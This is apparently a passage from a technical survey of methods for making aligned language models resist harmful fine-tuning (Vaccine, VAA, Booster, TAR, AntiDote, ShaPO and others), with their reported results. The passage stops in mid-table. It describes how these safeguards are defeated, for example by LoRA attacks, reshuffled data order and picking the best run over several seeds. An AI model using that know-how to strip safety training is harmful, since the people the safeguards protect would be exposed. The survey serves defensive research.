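Vaccine and T-Vaccine treat all alignment examples alike. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning affects some examples more than others. They call an example forgotten if the model's answer to it turns from safe to harmful at any point during fine-tuning. Adding 10% or 20% harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples. Many of the same examples were forgotten across different shares of harmful data and different user tasks, and their loss rose faster than that of other examples when the weights moved.

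Their method, VAA, begins with a rehearsal. The developer fine-tunes an aligned model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and records which alignment examples it forgets. These form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group. The developer then aligns the model again with the objective

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|}$$

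where ℓ_i is the supervised loss on examples from group i and α is the perturbation radius. The perturbation applies to the weights, so VAA is closer to sharpness-aware minimization than to Vaccine. The mixing weight λ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns the safe answers before it has to keep them under perturbation.

An adversarial sampler decides which group to train on. It draws group i with probability q_i, and after each draw it updates

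$$q_i \leftarrow q_i \exp\!\big(\eta\, f_i/q_i\big)$$

and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The step size η sets how fast they change. A group with a high loss gains probability, so training concentrates on whichever group is doing worse. Dividing by q_i makes up for the fact that a rarely drawn group gets few updates. Without the sampler, the invulnerable group would dominate training because it is much larger.

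Chen, Han and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the aligned models instead of using LoRA, with 1,000 user examples and five epochs. These are the harmful scores on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with film reviews as the user's task:

| Alignment | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 27.7 | 36.7 |
| VAA | 12.4 | 20.0 | 25.3 |

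Averaged over four user tasks with 10% harmful data, ordinary alignment scored 34.5, Vaccine 31.3 and VAA 24.8. VAA kept task accuracy at the same level as ordinary alignment. Compared with ordinary alignment, VAA needed about 1.5 times as many backward passes and Vaccine needed twice as many.

The question about Vaccine's starting point applies to VAA too. VAA leads ordinary alignment by 10.8 points on clean data and by 13.5 when 20% of the data is harmful, so most of the lead doesn't depend on harmful data. Some of it may be protection against the damage that harmless fine-tuning does. The lead also stopped growing after the first epoch. With 10% harmful data, the ordinary model's score worsened from 27.7 after one epoch to 32.9 after five, while VAA's worsened from 14.6 to 20.0.

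Perturbing the weights accounts for only part of the gain. A version of VAA without groups scored 26.4, about halfway between ordinary alignment and the full method. Training only on the vulnerable group was worse, at 29.3, so the easily forgotten examples are not enough on their own. The ablations vary the grouping and the sampling but don't remove the perturbation, so it is unknown how balanced sampling would perform without it. The groups transferred between models. Using the groups found on Llama, VAA lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score after five epochs from 33.1 to 22.1, while Vaccine lowered it to 29.5.

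### No test on a preference loss

Vaccine, T-Vaccine and VAA all perturb a supervised loss and use no preference pairs. Huang and colleagues list weak extension to RLHF as a limitation of Vaccine and say they lacked the computing resources, because RLHF has to keep several models in memory. Liu and colleagues report the same limitation for T-Vaccine and give the same reason.

DPO would need less memory, and Sheshadri and colleagues had already perturbed activations inside a DPO loss, so there is no technical obstacle to a DPO version of Vaccine. It is hard to predict whether it would resist harmful fine-tuning any better. Unlike these supervised losses, DPO also lowers the probability of the harmful answer, which an attacker's data trains the model to give again.

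## Simulating a fine-tuning attack during alignment: Booster and TAR

Vaccine and VAA prepare a model for the small change that most damages its safe answers. Each step of fine-tuning on harmful data instead moves the weights in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely, and the loss of safe answers is a by-product. These two changes can differ, because a model can also lose its safe answers by writing gibberish. Sheshadri and colleagues addressed the same problem in activation space by giving their adversary a harmful answer to aim for. Developers can do something similar with weights by training on their own harmful examples inside the training loop and using the resulting change as the perturbation.

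*Booster* motivates this approach with an experiment on an aligned Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning only on harmful examples quickly lowered the loss on harmful answers, including answers outside the training set, and the model's harmful score rose. Fine-tuning on film reviews slightly raised that loss and left the harmful score almost unchanged. If alignment breaks because the loss on harmful answers falls, a defence can try to slow that fall.

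### One simulated step

Write f for the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and h for the loss on harmful answers. In all of Booster's experiments both are supervised losses, with no preference pairs. Booster solves

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\Big(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\Big)\right)$$

The bracketed term is how much the harmful loss falls after one step of an attacker's training. The step length α corresponds to the perturbation radius, and λ is the weight on the bracketed term.

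For a short step, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖. To first order, Booster is therefore a gradient penalty like that of Zhao and colleagues, applied to harmful answers, and *Booster* acknowledges the resemblance. If the harmful gradient has length 5 and α is 0.1, one simulated step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5, which adds about 2.5 to the training loss at the default λ of 5. Shrinking the gradient to length 0.5 reduces the penalty to about 0.25, and an attacker who takes the same step lowers the harmful loss by a tenth as much.

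An exact gradient of the bracket would have to account for how the displaced point moves as the weights change, which requires second derivatives. Booster leaves that part out. For small α the omission costs little, because the simulated step already points in the steepest direction, and slightly turning a steepest direction has no first-order effect on how far the loss falls. One update then takes three forward and backward passes:

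1. Compute the gradient of f on a batch of safe answers.
2. Compute the gradient of h on a batch of harmful answers.
3. Move the weights a distance α against that second gradient, and compute the gradient of h again at the displaced point w′.

The developer then returns to the original weights and applies

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\big)\Big)$$

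where η is the learning rate. Aligning Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours this way, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary alignment and 1.06 for Vaccine.

The penalty flattens the harmful loss without raising it much. Ordinary alignment raised the average harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. A typical token of a harmful answer still had a probability of about 18% after Booster, against 2% after ordinary alignment, so Booster's protection doesn't come from making the harmful text itself improbable. Yet both models refused nearly everything before the attack. A model can refuse this reliably and still have a low harmful loss if it almost always opens with a refusal while its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer stay as they were. *Booster* calls the low starting loss a strange phenomenon and offers only a conjecture about it.

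### Results against Vaccine and RepNoise

The other rival in Booster's tests, RepNoise, simulates no attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves the information needed for harmful answers in place and merely routes around it. They try to destroy that information with a supervised loss in three parts:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - b\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

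The first part keeps harmless answers likely, the middle part pushes the hidden activations of harmful text towards random noise at every layer, and the last part makes harmful answers unlikely. The constants a and b set the balance between the parts.

RepNoise's original results were very strong. The attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at one of three learning rates, and a classifier rated the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended baseline scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and RepNoise between 0.08 and 0.13. Vaccine scored 0.28 against the weakest attack and at least 0.70 against the rest. RepNoise also remained effective when Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defence. Its protection depended on the early layers. The protection disappeared when the first ten or so were frozen during training, while freezing the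 last twelve made almost no difference.

They also report that higher learning rates with more data defeated it, as did an attack with a different set of harmful questions.

*Booster* tested all these methods with LoRA and a mix of harmful and ordinary user data. The table gives harmful scores on 1,000 requests. Unless the first column lists a different setting, the model is Llama-2-7B, the task is labelling film reviews, and the user's data has 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

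| Setting | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 20% harmful | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 2,500 examples | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| News classification | 30.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 7.1 |
| School mathematics | 23.2 | 23.8 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| General instructions (700 examples) | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 11.2 |
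| Qwen2-7B | 25.5 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 1.6 |

All four methods scored below 2 on clean film reviews, so Booster's lead comes from resisting harmful data, not from a better starting point. The lead is far too large to be chance in most rows. The exceptions are mathematics, where Vaccine does about as well, and general instructions, where Booster is no better than RepNoise. Booster does not reduce task accuracy. With 2,500 examples, half of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

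RepNoise hardly helps here, though it helped a lot in its original experiments. Rosati and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its settings, so researchers comparing it with their own method may have missed good ones. The two sets of experiments also used different starting models and different kinds of fine-tuning.

Booster has the same problem. With α at 0.01 the harmful score was 4.7, with 0.1 it was 8.3, and with 0.5 it was 72.4, more than twice the score with no defence. Raising λ from 20 to 100 took the score from 5.2 to 77.2. The best settings also depend on the user's task, which the company doesn't know when it aligns the model. The simulation needs little data. With 50 harmful examples the score was 5.1, though with 20 it was 54.0. But those examples came from the same source as the attacker's, and *Booster* doesn't test examples from a different source.

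### Sixty-four simulated steps

One simulated training step is a crude imitation of someone who downloads a model and trains it for hours. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulate 64 steps in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published at almost the same time as Booster. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is for developers who publish their models' weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the weights in any way but can't afford a large fraction of what the original training cost.

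TAR starts from a model with some ordinary safeguard and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack drawn from a small set. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low if the safeguard still works at those weights. L_retain preserves general ability by training on harmless text and keeping the hidden activations on that text close to the starting model's.

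Differentiating through 64 training steps would take far too much compute, so TAR uses the same shortcut as SAM and Booster. It treats the attack as a fixed displacement, computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. A single 64-step run also provides many attacks, because its intermediate points are shorter attacks. TAR computes the loss at, for example, every fourth point.

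The simulated attack lowers a supervised loss on harmful text, whereas δ in the min–max problem is chosen to maximize the defender's loss. The attack also has no radius to bound it, so the number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the weights move.

### Entropy for knowledge, DPO for refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with the obvious choice for L_TR, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell as usual. *Booster* reports a similar failure in an early version, where the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

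To keep a model from relearning hazardous knowledge, TAR instead uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Training rewards high entropy on hazardous text after the simulated attack. Entropy reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely, and for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that maximum is about 11.8. With this loss, the attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

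For refusals, L_TR is the DPO loss. The simulated attacker fine-tunes on the rejected answers in Anthropic's preference data. The defender then computes the loss at the attacked weights, with a refusal as the preferred answer and the original, unattacked model as the reference. This version of TAR therefore perturbs the weights adversarially during preference optimization, though the attack itself is supervised fine-tuning.

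The DPO version is also the weaker of the two. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models for ten epochs, in five variations, on 541 examples of compliance with harmful requests. They then tried a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Jailbreak success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Same, with representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
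| Same, with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-2-7B with RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |

(Representation rerouting trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests no longer resemble the original ones.)

TAR lowers the final success rate by less than nine points, but it also makes the model twice as easy to jailbreak before any tampering and clearly worse at conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues accept the greater vulnerability to jailbreaks because they were optimizing for behaviour after tampering, and they suggest starting from a stronger safeguard.

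By the end of TAR's training, the model favoured refusals over harmful answers nearly 100% of the time at every point of the simulated attacks. However, nearly two thirds of jailbreaks worked after the test attacks, which used other data and ran for roughly 170 to 340 steps. The change in attacks may explain this, but the DPO loss may also be a poor proxy for refusal, since a model can favour a refusal over one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer.

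### Red-teaming with up to 26 attacks

The entropy version did much better. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology safeguard with 26 kinds of fine-tuning and the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards with 24. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default and varied in data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, and whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles activations. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated subjects, first with no defence and then with TAR.

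| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The protection extends well beyond the attacks simulated in training, since the test attacks ran almost eight times as long. Simulating longer attacks also kept the attacker's loss high for longer, so a developer can get more protection by using more compute. The defense lowers general knowledge scores by about ten points. In biology, a gentler setting kept 62.5% on unrelated subjects and still held the attacked model to 39.9%, so much of the protection is possible with a smaller loss of general knowledge.

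The averages overstate how well TAR would withstand a real attacker, who needs only one method that works. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks used a dataset that the simulated attacks had also drawn on, and 24 changed all the weights. Two trained only on harmless text. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range. During training, every simulated attack had changed all the weights, at one of two learning rates. The lack of LoRA attacks in training is a serious gap because LoRA needs less hardware, so an attacker with little hardware would try it first.

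They argue that such gaps are easy to patch. One two-stage attack had broken earlier versions of the defense, bringing biology accuracy back to 58.7%. Once they added a 64-step version of that attack to training, the full-length attack reached only 29.7%, and average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The patch helped against other attacks too, but the developer had to know about the two-stage attack first.

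TAR also seems to protect partly by making the model fragile. When the hazardous knowledge stayed hidden after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as acceptable because an attacker gains little from a ruined model. But an honest user whose data happens to contain some hazardous text would damage the model in the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning still works. Training on economics texts raised the economics score of the model with biology safeguards from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

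### A reshuffled dataset

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and both defences failed under some of their attacks. One of their changes to the attack on TAR was to reorder the training examples, and at 1,000 fine-tuning steps TAR's protection depended on that order.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to their own evaluation, where a software library had replaced their random seeds with a default. Every data order in their test attacks had therefore already occurred in the simulated ones, so the original tests could not show what happened with a new order. After fixing the fault, they ran one 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps each time, and then the runs diverged. The 500-step results above come from the corrected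 tests, averaged over three seeds.

They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of hazardous text. TAR had been training the model to keep this material, which left a weakness that prompts could exploit. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model.

Neither change required any skill from the attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a published model can get a new data order by rerunning the attack, and can keep the best of several runs. A defence for published weights should therefore be judged by its worst run over many seeds, but few results in this field include that figure.

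*Booster* replies that these are corner cases and that research on alignment-stage defences remains necessary, even if they may face unforeseeable attacks. A reshuffled dataset is hardly a corner case for published weights, because the attacker can choose the seed. The reply is more persuasive for the hosted fine-tuning services that Booster was designed for, where the company chooses it.

### A network that generates the attack

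Simulating 64 attack steps for every training step is slow. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated attack with a second neural network. This network takes the defender's hidden activations on a harmful request as input and generates a pair of LoRA matrices that change the weights of one layer. The attack therefore takes a single forward pass and adapts to the model's current state. The method is unrelated to the earlier *Antidote*, which repairs a model after fine-tuning.

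Both sides train on a preference loss. Let θ′ be the defender's weights with the generated matrices added, y_s a safe answer and y_h a harmful one. The defender minimizes

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_s\mid x) - \log\pi_{\theta'}(y_h\mid x)\big)$$

and the attacking network minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped. This is DPO without the reference model. The two take turns, one holding still while the other trains. The defender also learns from ordinary tasks with the generated matrices removed, so that the attack doesn't distort what it learns about being useful.

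The main test covered ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that was 20% harmful. These are the harmful scores for three of them, with the average over all ten:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya Expanse 8B | Gemma-3-27B | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 38.1 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| RepNoise | 37.5 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| Vaccine | 31.8 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
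| TAR | 28.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Booster | 8.8 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| AntiDote | 5.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.4 |

AntiDote has the best average, but Booster comes within about two points of it with a supervised loss and one simulated step. Booster was slightly ahead on Aya, and it scored 6.5 against AntiDote's 8.8 when the user's task was school mathematics. These results give little reason to think that the preference loss or the learned attacker accounts for most of the protection. The test is also milder than the threat Sanyal and colleagues describe, which is an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights.

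Sanyal and colleagues tried 52 further attacks, many of them jailbreaks, and AntiDote kept its harmful score low on most. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote when the prompt framed a request as hypothetical or surrounded it with harmless instructions. They think such prompts produce activations that look normal, so a defence trained on suspicious activations has little to detect.

### Flattening the harmful loss

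Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reach almost the same alignment loss as Booster by thinking about sharpness. They want a model whose harmful loss is flat, and define its sharpness as the furthest that loss can fall within a radius ρ:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Estimating the minimum with one step gives Booster's bracket. The difference is that Booster's λ is constant, while Antibody recomputes it at every step. With s for the gradient of the sharpness, g for the gradient of the alignment loss and ξ for a small constant,

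$$\lambda_t = \max\Big\{0,\ \xi - \frac{s\cdot g}{\|s\|^2}\Big\}$$

If s = (2, 0), g = (1, 3) and ξ = 0.1, the ordinary alignment step already makes the harmful loss flatter, so λ is 0. If g is (−1, 3) instead, the step would make the harmful loss sharper, so λ is 0.6 to counteract this.

Antibody has two more parts. During alignment, it simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to refuse at the resulting weights. During the user's fine-tuning, it compares the probability the model assigns to each example's answer with the probability it assigns to a generic refusal, and gives less weight to examples where the refusal is relatively likely. Harmful examples therefore have little effect as long as the model still tends to refuse them. All of these losses are supervised. Because the reweighting happens during the user's fine-tuning, Antibody is only partly an alignment-stage defence.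 The reweighting also can't protect published weights, because an attacker would leave it out.

Most of the benefit comes from these additions. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data. Flattening the harmful loss lowered the harmful score from 23.9 under ordinary alignment to 13.0. Adding the reweighting lowered it to 4.4, and the refusal term lowered it to 1.2. Booster scored 9.1 in the same setting, so the adaptive λ shows no advantage over a constant one. The full method was weakest on general instructions, where it scored 24.2, compared with 36.9 for Booster and 39.5 for ordinary alignment.

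### Perturbing activations and weights together

Vaccine's perturbation and Booster's simulated step act on different parts of the model, so a developer can use both. Akram and colleagues combine them in VaccineBooster, the hybrid that produced the least harmful text in their ten-prompt test. All three versions refused every request before the attack, which fine-tuned them on 500 examples, all harmful. VaccineBooster trains with a supervised loss, and each update takes four passes, two on harmful answers and two on safe ones.

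| Defence | Moderation score | Requests refused after attack |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 0.329 | 40% |
| Booster's term only | 0.401 | 50% |
| Vaccine's perturbation only | 0.411 | 30% |

The second run used identical settings and refused twice as many requests, so differences of this size in the last column mean little. Booster's term may also have had no effect. Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, while *Booster* used 5 and found that even 0.1 left a harmful score of 25.6. At a five-thousandth of the usual strength, the Booster-only model may have been close to an ordinary aligned one, but there is no undefended baseline to check this against.

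*Booster* contains a better test of the same combination, with λ at an effective strength and 1,000 test requests. With only 500 alignment examples, the average harmful score over five sizes of user dataset was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the two together. The combination had the lowest score at every size, so perturbing the activations seems to add a little to simulating the attack. With 2,500 user examples, 250 of them harmful, the combination still scored 68.7.

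## Perturbing weights inside DPO and reward training: sharpness-aware methods

TAR's refusal version and AntiDote use preference losses, but their adversaries simulate someone fine-tuning the model. A more direct approach applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the DPO loss, where the adversary is the small weight change that most disrupts the model's ranking of two answers. Two groups published versions in 2026, aiming to make models handle unfamiliar requests, wrong labels and a known fault in DPO. Neither tested harmful fine-tuning. Researchers also use similar perturbations in RLHF to try to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

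### Finding the neurons tied to safety

In sharpness-aware preference optimization (ShaPO), Yang and colleagues limit the adversarial perturbation to a small part of the network. They argue that flattening the loss in every direction also restricts weights that are unrelated to safety and that the model may need for unfamiliar requests.

To find the relevant part, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the final layer's activations and predicts whether an answer is safe. The trained probe amounts to one direction p in activation space. Each neuron j adds a fixed vector v_j to the activations when it is active, and ShaPO gives it the score

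$$s_j = |\langle v_j, p\rangle|$$

A neuron scores high if it pushes the activations strongly towards "safe" or "unsafe". The top 1% of neurons form the safety subspace S. ShaPO then runs SAM on the DPO loss, but the adversary displaces only the weights in S. The reference model stays unchanged, and the gradient at the displaced point updates all the weights.

Only every fifth update uses the displaced point. Training LLaMA-3-8B took 89 minutes instead of 46, and Pythia-2.8B took 21 instead of 16.

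The choice of neurons is based on a preliminary experiment. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, those at the top of this ranking, produced over 80% of the worst-case increase in the loss, while perturbing randomly chosen neurons produced much less. Perturbing the top 1% produced over 90% of the increase, and in later tests it also led to the fewest unsafe answers on unfamiliar benchmarks.

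But this concentration also suggests that ShaPO should differ little from ordinary SAM. To first order, the worst-case rise is ρ‖g‖ when the adversary can move every weight and ρ‖g_S‖ when it can move only those in S. If the second is 90% of the first, the two perturbations point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

It is also unclear how much the probe's direction has to do with harm. Yang and colleagues list the words closest to that direction in each model. For LLaMA-3.2-3B they are mostly profanity, along with "immoral" and "hypocrisy", while for Qwen2.5-7B most are fragments of code with no obvious connection to safety.

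### What the perturbation adds to DPO

Yang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of answer pairs with safety labels. They tested on its held-out part and on four other benchmarks (Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HH-RLHF and SaladBench). Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and the table gives the average percentage they rated unsafe on the four other benchmarks. IPO is the loss CAPO uses, and cDPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO are variants of DPO that allow for errors in the preference data.

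| Training | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 23.0 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 14.4 |
| IPO | 42.6 | 8.5 | 20.4 | 14.0 |
| cDPO | 41.9 | 19.1 | 30.7 | 21.3 |
| rDPO | 39.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 23.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ShaPO | 7.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| ShaPO with a reward model | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On LLaMA-3-8B, ShaPO seems to reduce unsafe answers from 22.9% to 1.4%, but almost none of that reduction comes from the perturbation. The table below shows ablations on the same model that separate the method's components, with results again averaged across the two judges.

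| Loss | Weights perturbed | Held-out PKU-SafeRLHF | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| DPO | random 1% of neurons | 20.6 | 22.7 |
| DPO | all | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| DPO | safety neurons | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| DPO with reward model | none | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| DPO with reward model | safety neurons | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Dr.DPO | none | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | none | 1.9 | 1.3 |
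| Dr.DPO with reward model | safety neurons | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Perturbing the safety neurons lowered plain DPO's rate by less than three points, while switching from DPO to Dr.DPO lowered it by almost 21 points. The headline results for ShaPO with a reward model are the last row of this table, so they build on Dr.DPO. The version without a reward model must also build on a stronger loss than plain DPO, since perturbing plain DPO leaves the rate at 20.2%.

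Confining the perturbation scored 0.8 points higher than perturbing everything on unfamiliar benchmarks and 1.3 points lower on familiar data. Without repeated training runs, differences this small could be due to chance. They fit the expectation that the two perturbations are nearly the same. The comparison doesn't include a gradient penalty or random noise. Its "random" version still uses an adversarial perturbation, but applies it only to randomly chosen neurons.

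The strongest evidence for the perturbation comes from models that start out worse and from failures that remain after other improvements. When added to Dr.DPO with a reward model, it roughly halved the few remaining unsafe answers. On Pythia-2.8B, the weakest model, ShaPO's rate of unsafe answers was a third of Dr.DPO's. One judge flagged 19.9% of the Dr.DPO model's answers on HH-RLHF and 1.7% of ShaPO's, a gap far too large to be noise in the test prompts.

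A model that refused every request would do very well on all five benchmarks. Yang and colleagues see no sign of excessive caution in ShaPO, because a judge also preferred its answers more often. On LLaMA-3-8B, its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 85.5%, compared with 82.5% for Dr.DPO. But that comparison uses the same safety dataset, and they report no test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where continuous adversarial training did badly.

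They also didn't fine-tune the finished models on harmful data. Their analysis includes a formula for how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe, but they didn't test it against an attack. An attacker could also change the other 99% of neurons, which the adversary never perturbed during training.

### Reward models and flipped labels

The reward-level version of ShaPO replaces the yes-or-no label on each pair with a graded target. A reward model R that is already trained scores both answers, and the target is

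$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R(y_w)-R(y_l)]\big)$$

with β_r set to 10. A reward gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.73, so a clear but not overwhelming preference, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.993. The language model makes its own prediction p_θ of how likely the first answer is to win, based on how probable it finds each answer, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L = -\big[t\log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

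The adversary perturbs the language model's safety neurons and leaves the reward model unchanged. Training uses only stored answer pairs, so it needs no new samples.

To test robustness to bad supervision, Yang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the preference labels used to train Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, then evaluated the models on clean data. Plain DPO's win rate fell steeply as the share of wrong labels grew. Token-level ShaPO, which doesn't use a reward model, outperformed the DPO variants at every noise level, and reward-level ShaPO did best.

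However, the reward-level result provides little evidence about perturbations. Flipping a label swaps y_w and y_l, which turns t into 1−t and p_θ into 1−p_θ and leaves the loss above unchanged, so a wrong label cannot affect this term. The reward model had also been trained on the uncorrupted PKU-SafeRLHF data, so it supplied the information that the flips had removed.

Token-level ShaPO has no such help, so its lead is better evidence. Yang and colleagues attribute the lead to the way ShaPO handles gradients from wrong labels. A mislabelled pair produces a gradient that opposes those from the other pairs, and penalizing steepness and curvature along the safety neurons should limit how far that gradient can move them. This is robustness to errors during training, but anyone who fine-tunes the model later uses a new loss without this penalty.

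### Perturbing only the output layer

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, apply SAM to a different problem, which is that DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's from 10% to 1%. With β = 0.1, the loss still improves from 0.693 to 0.616. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lose go to other answers that nobody rated.

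Researchers call this the squeezing effect, or likelihood displacement. Most of the freed probability goes to whatever output was already most likely. In safety training that output may be a harmful answer, and Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO can make a model refuse less often as a result.

Luo and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. They study a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. This layer produces the logits, one score for each token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Take the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the target, and split it into components along directions of different curvature λ_k. One training step multiplies component k by approximately

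$$1-\eta\mu\,\big(\lambda_k+\tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the layer's input and ρ̃ is a rescaled perturbation radius, which is zero without SAM. For the preferred answer η is positive and the errors shrink. Pushing an answer down is equivalent to training on it with a negative η, so the errors grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature is high. With ημ = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, an error grows by 5% per step. Adding a perturbation with ρ̃ = −0.4 reduces that to 4%. Where the curvature is only 0.05, the perturbation changes almost nothing.

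The perturbation must have the same sign as the learning rate. A positive one would make the squeezing worse for the rejected answer. The usual SAM step has the right effect on both answers because the DPO loss already includes the rejected answer with a minus sign. The theory assumes fixed features and small steps, so it is only suggestive for a full language model. But when Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of preferred answers and kept the probability of the model's most confident answer from rising.

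Their method, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer's weights, which make up 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. Computing the perturbation requires only that layer's inputs and weights, which are already available after the ordinary forward pass, so there is no second pass through the whole network. Training takes 2–3% longer. Full SAM nearly doubled the time per step and ran out of memory on the same hardware.

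Most of the gains are in general quality. Adding the perturbation to DPO raised Pythia's win rate against human-preferred replies from 56.4% to 60.5% on Anthropic's dialogue data, and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries. It also raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%. Some of these gains may come from tuning, since Luo and colleagues tried three perturbation radii for each method. On the dialogue data, only one of four radii improved Pythia's win rate against the model it started from, and the largest radius lowered it by five points.

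They ran one safety experiment, on Gemma-2B-IT, with refusals of harmful requests from SorryBench as the measure:

| Training | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, test requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
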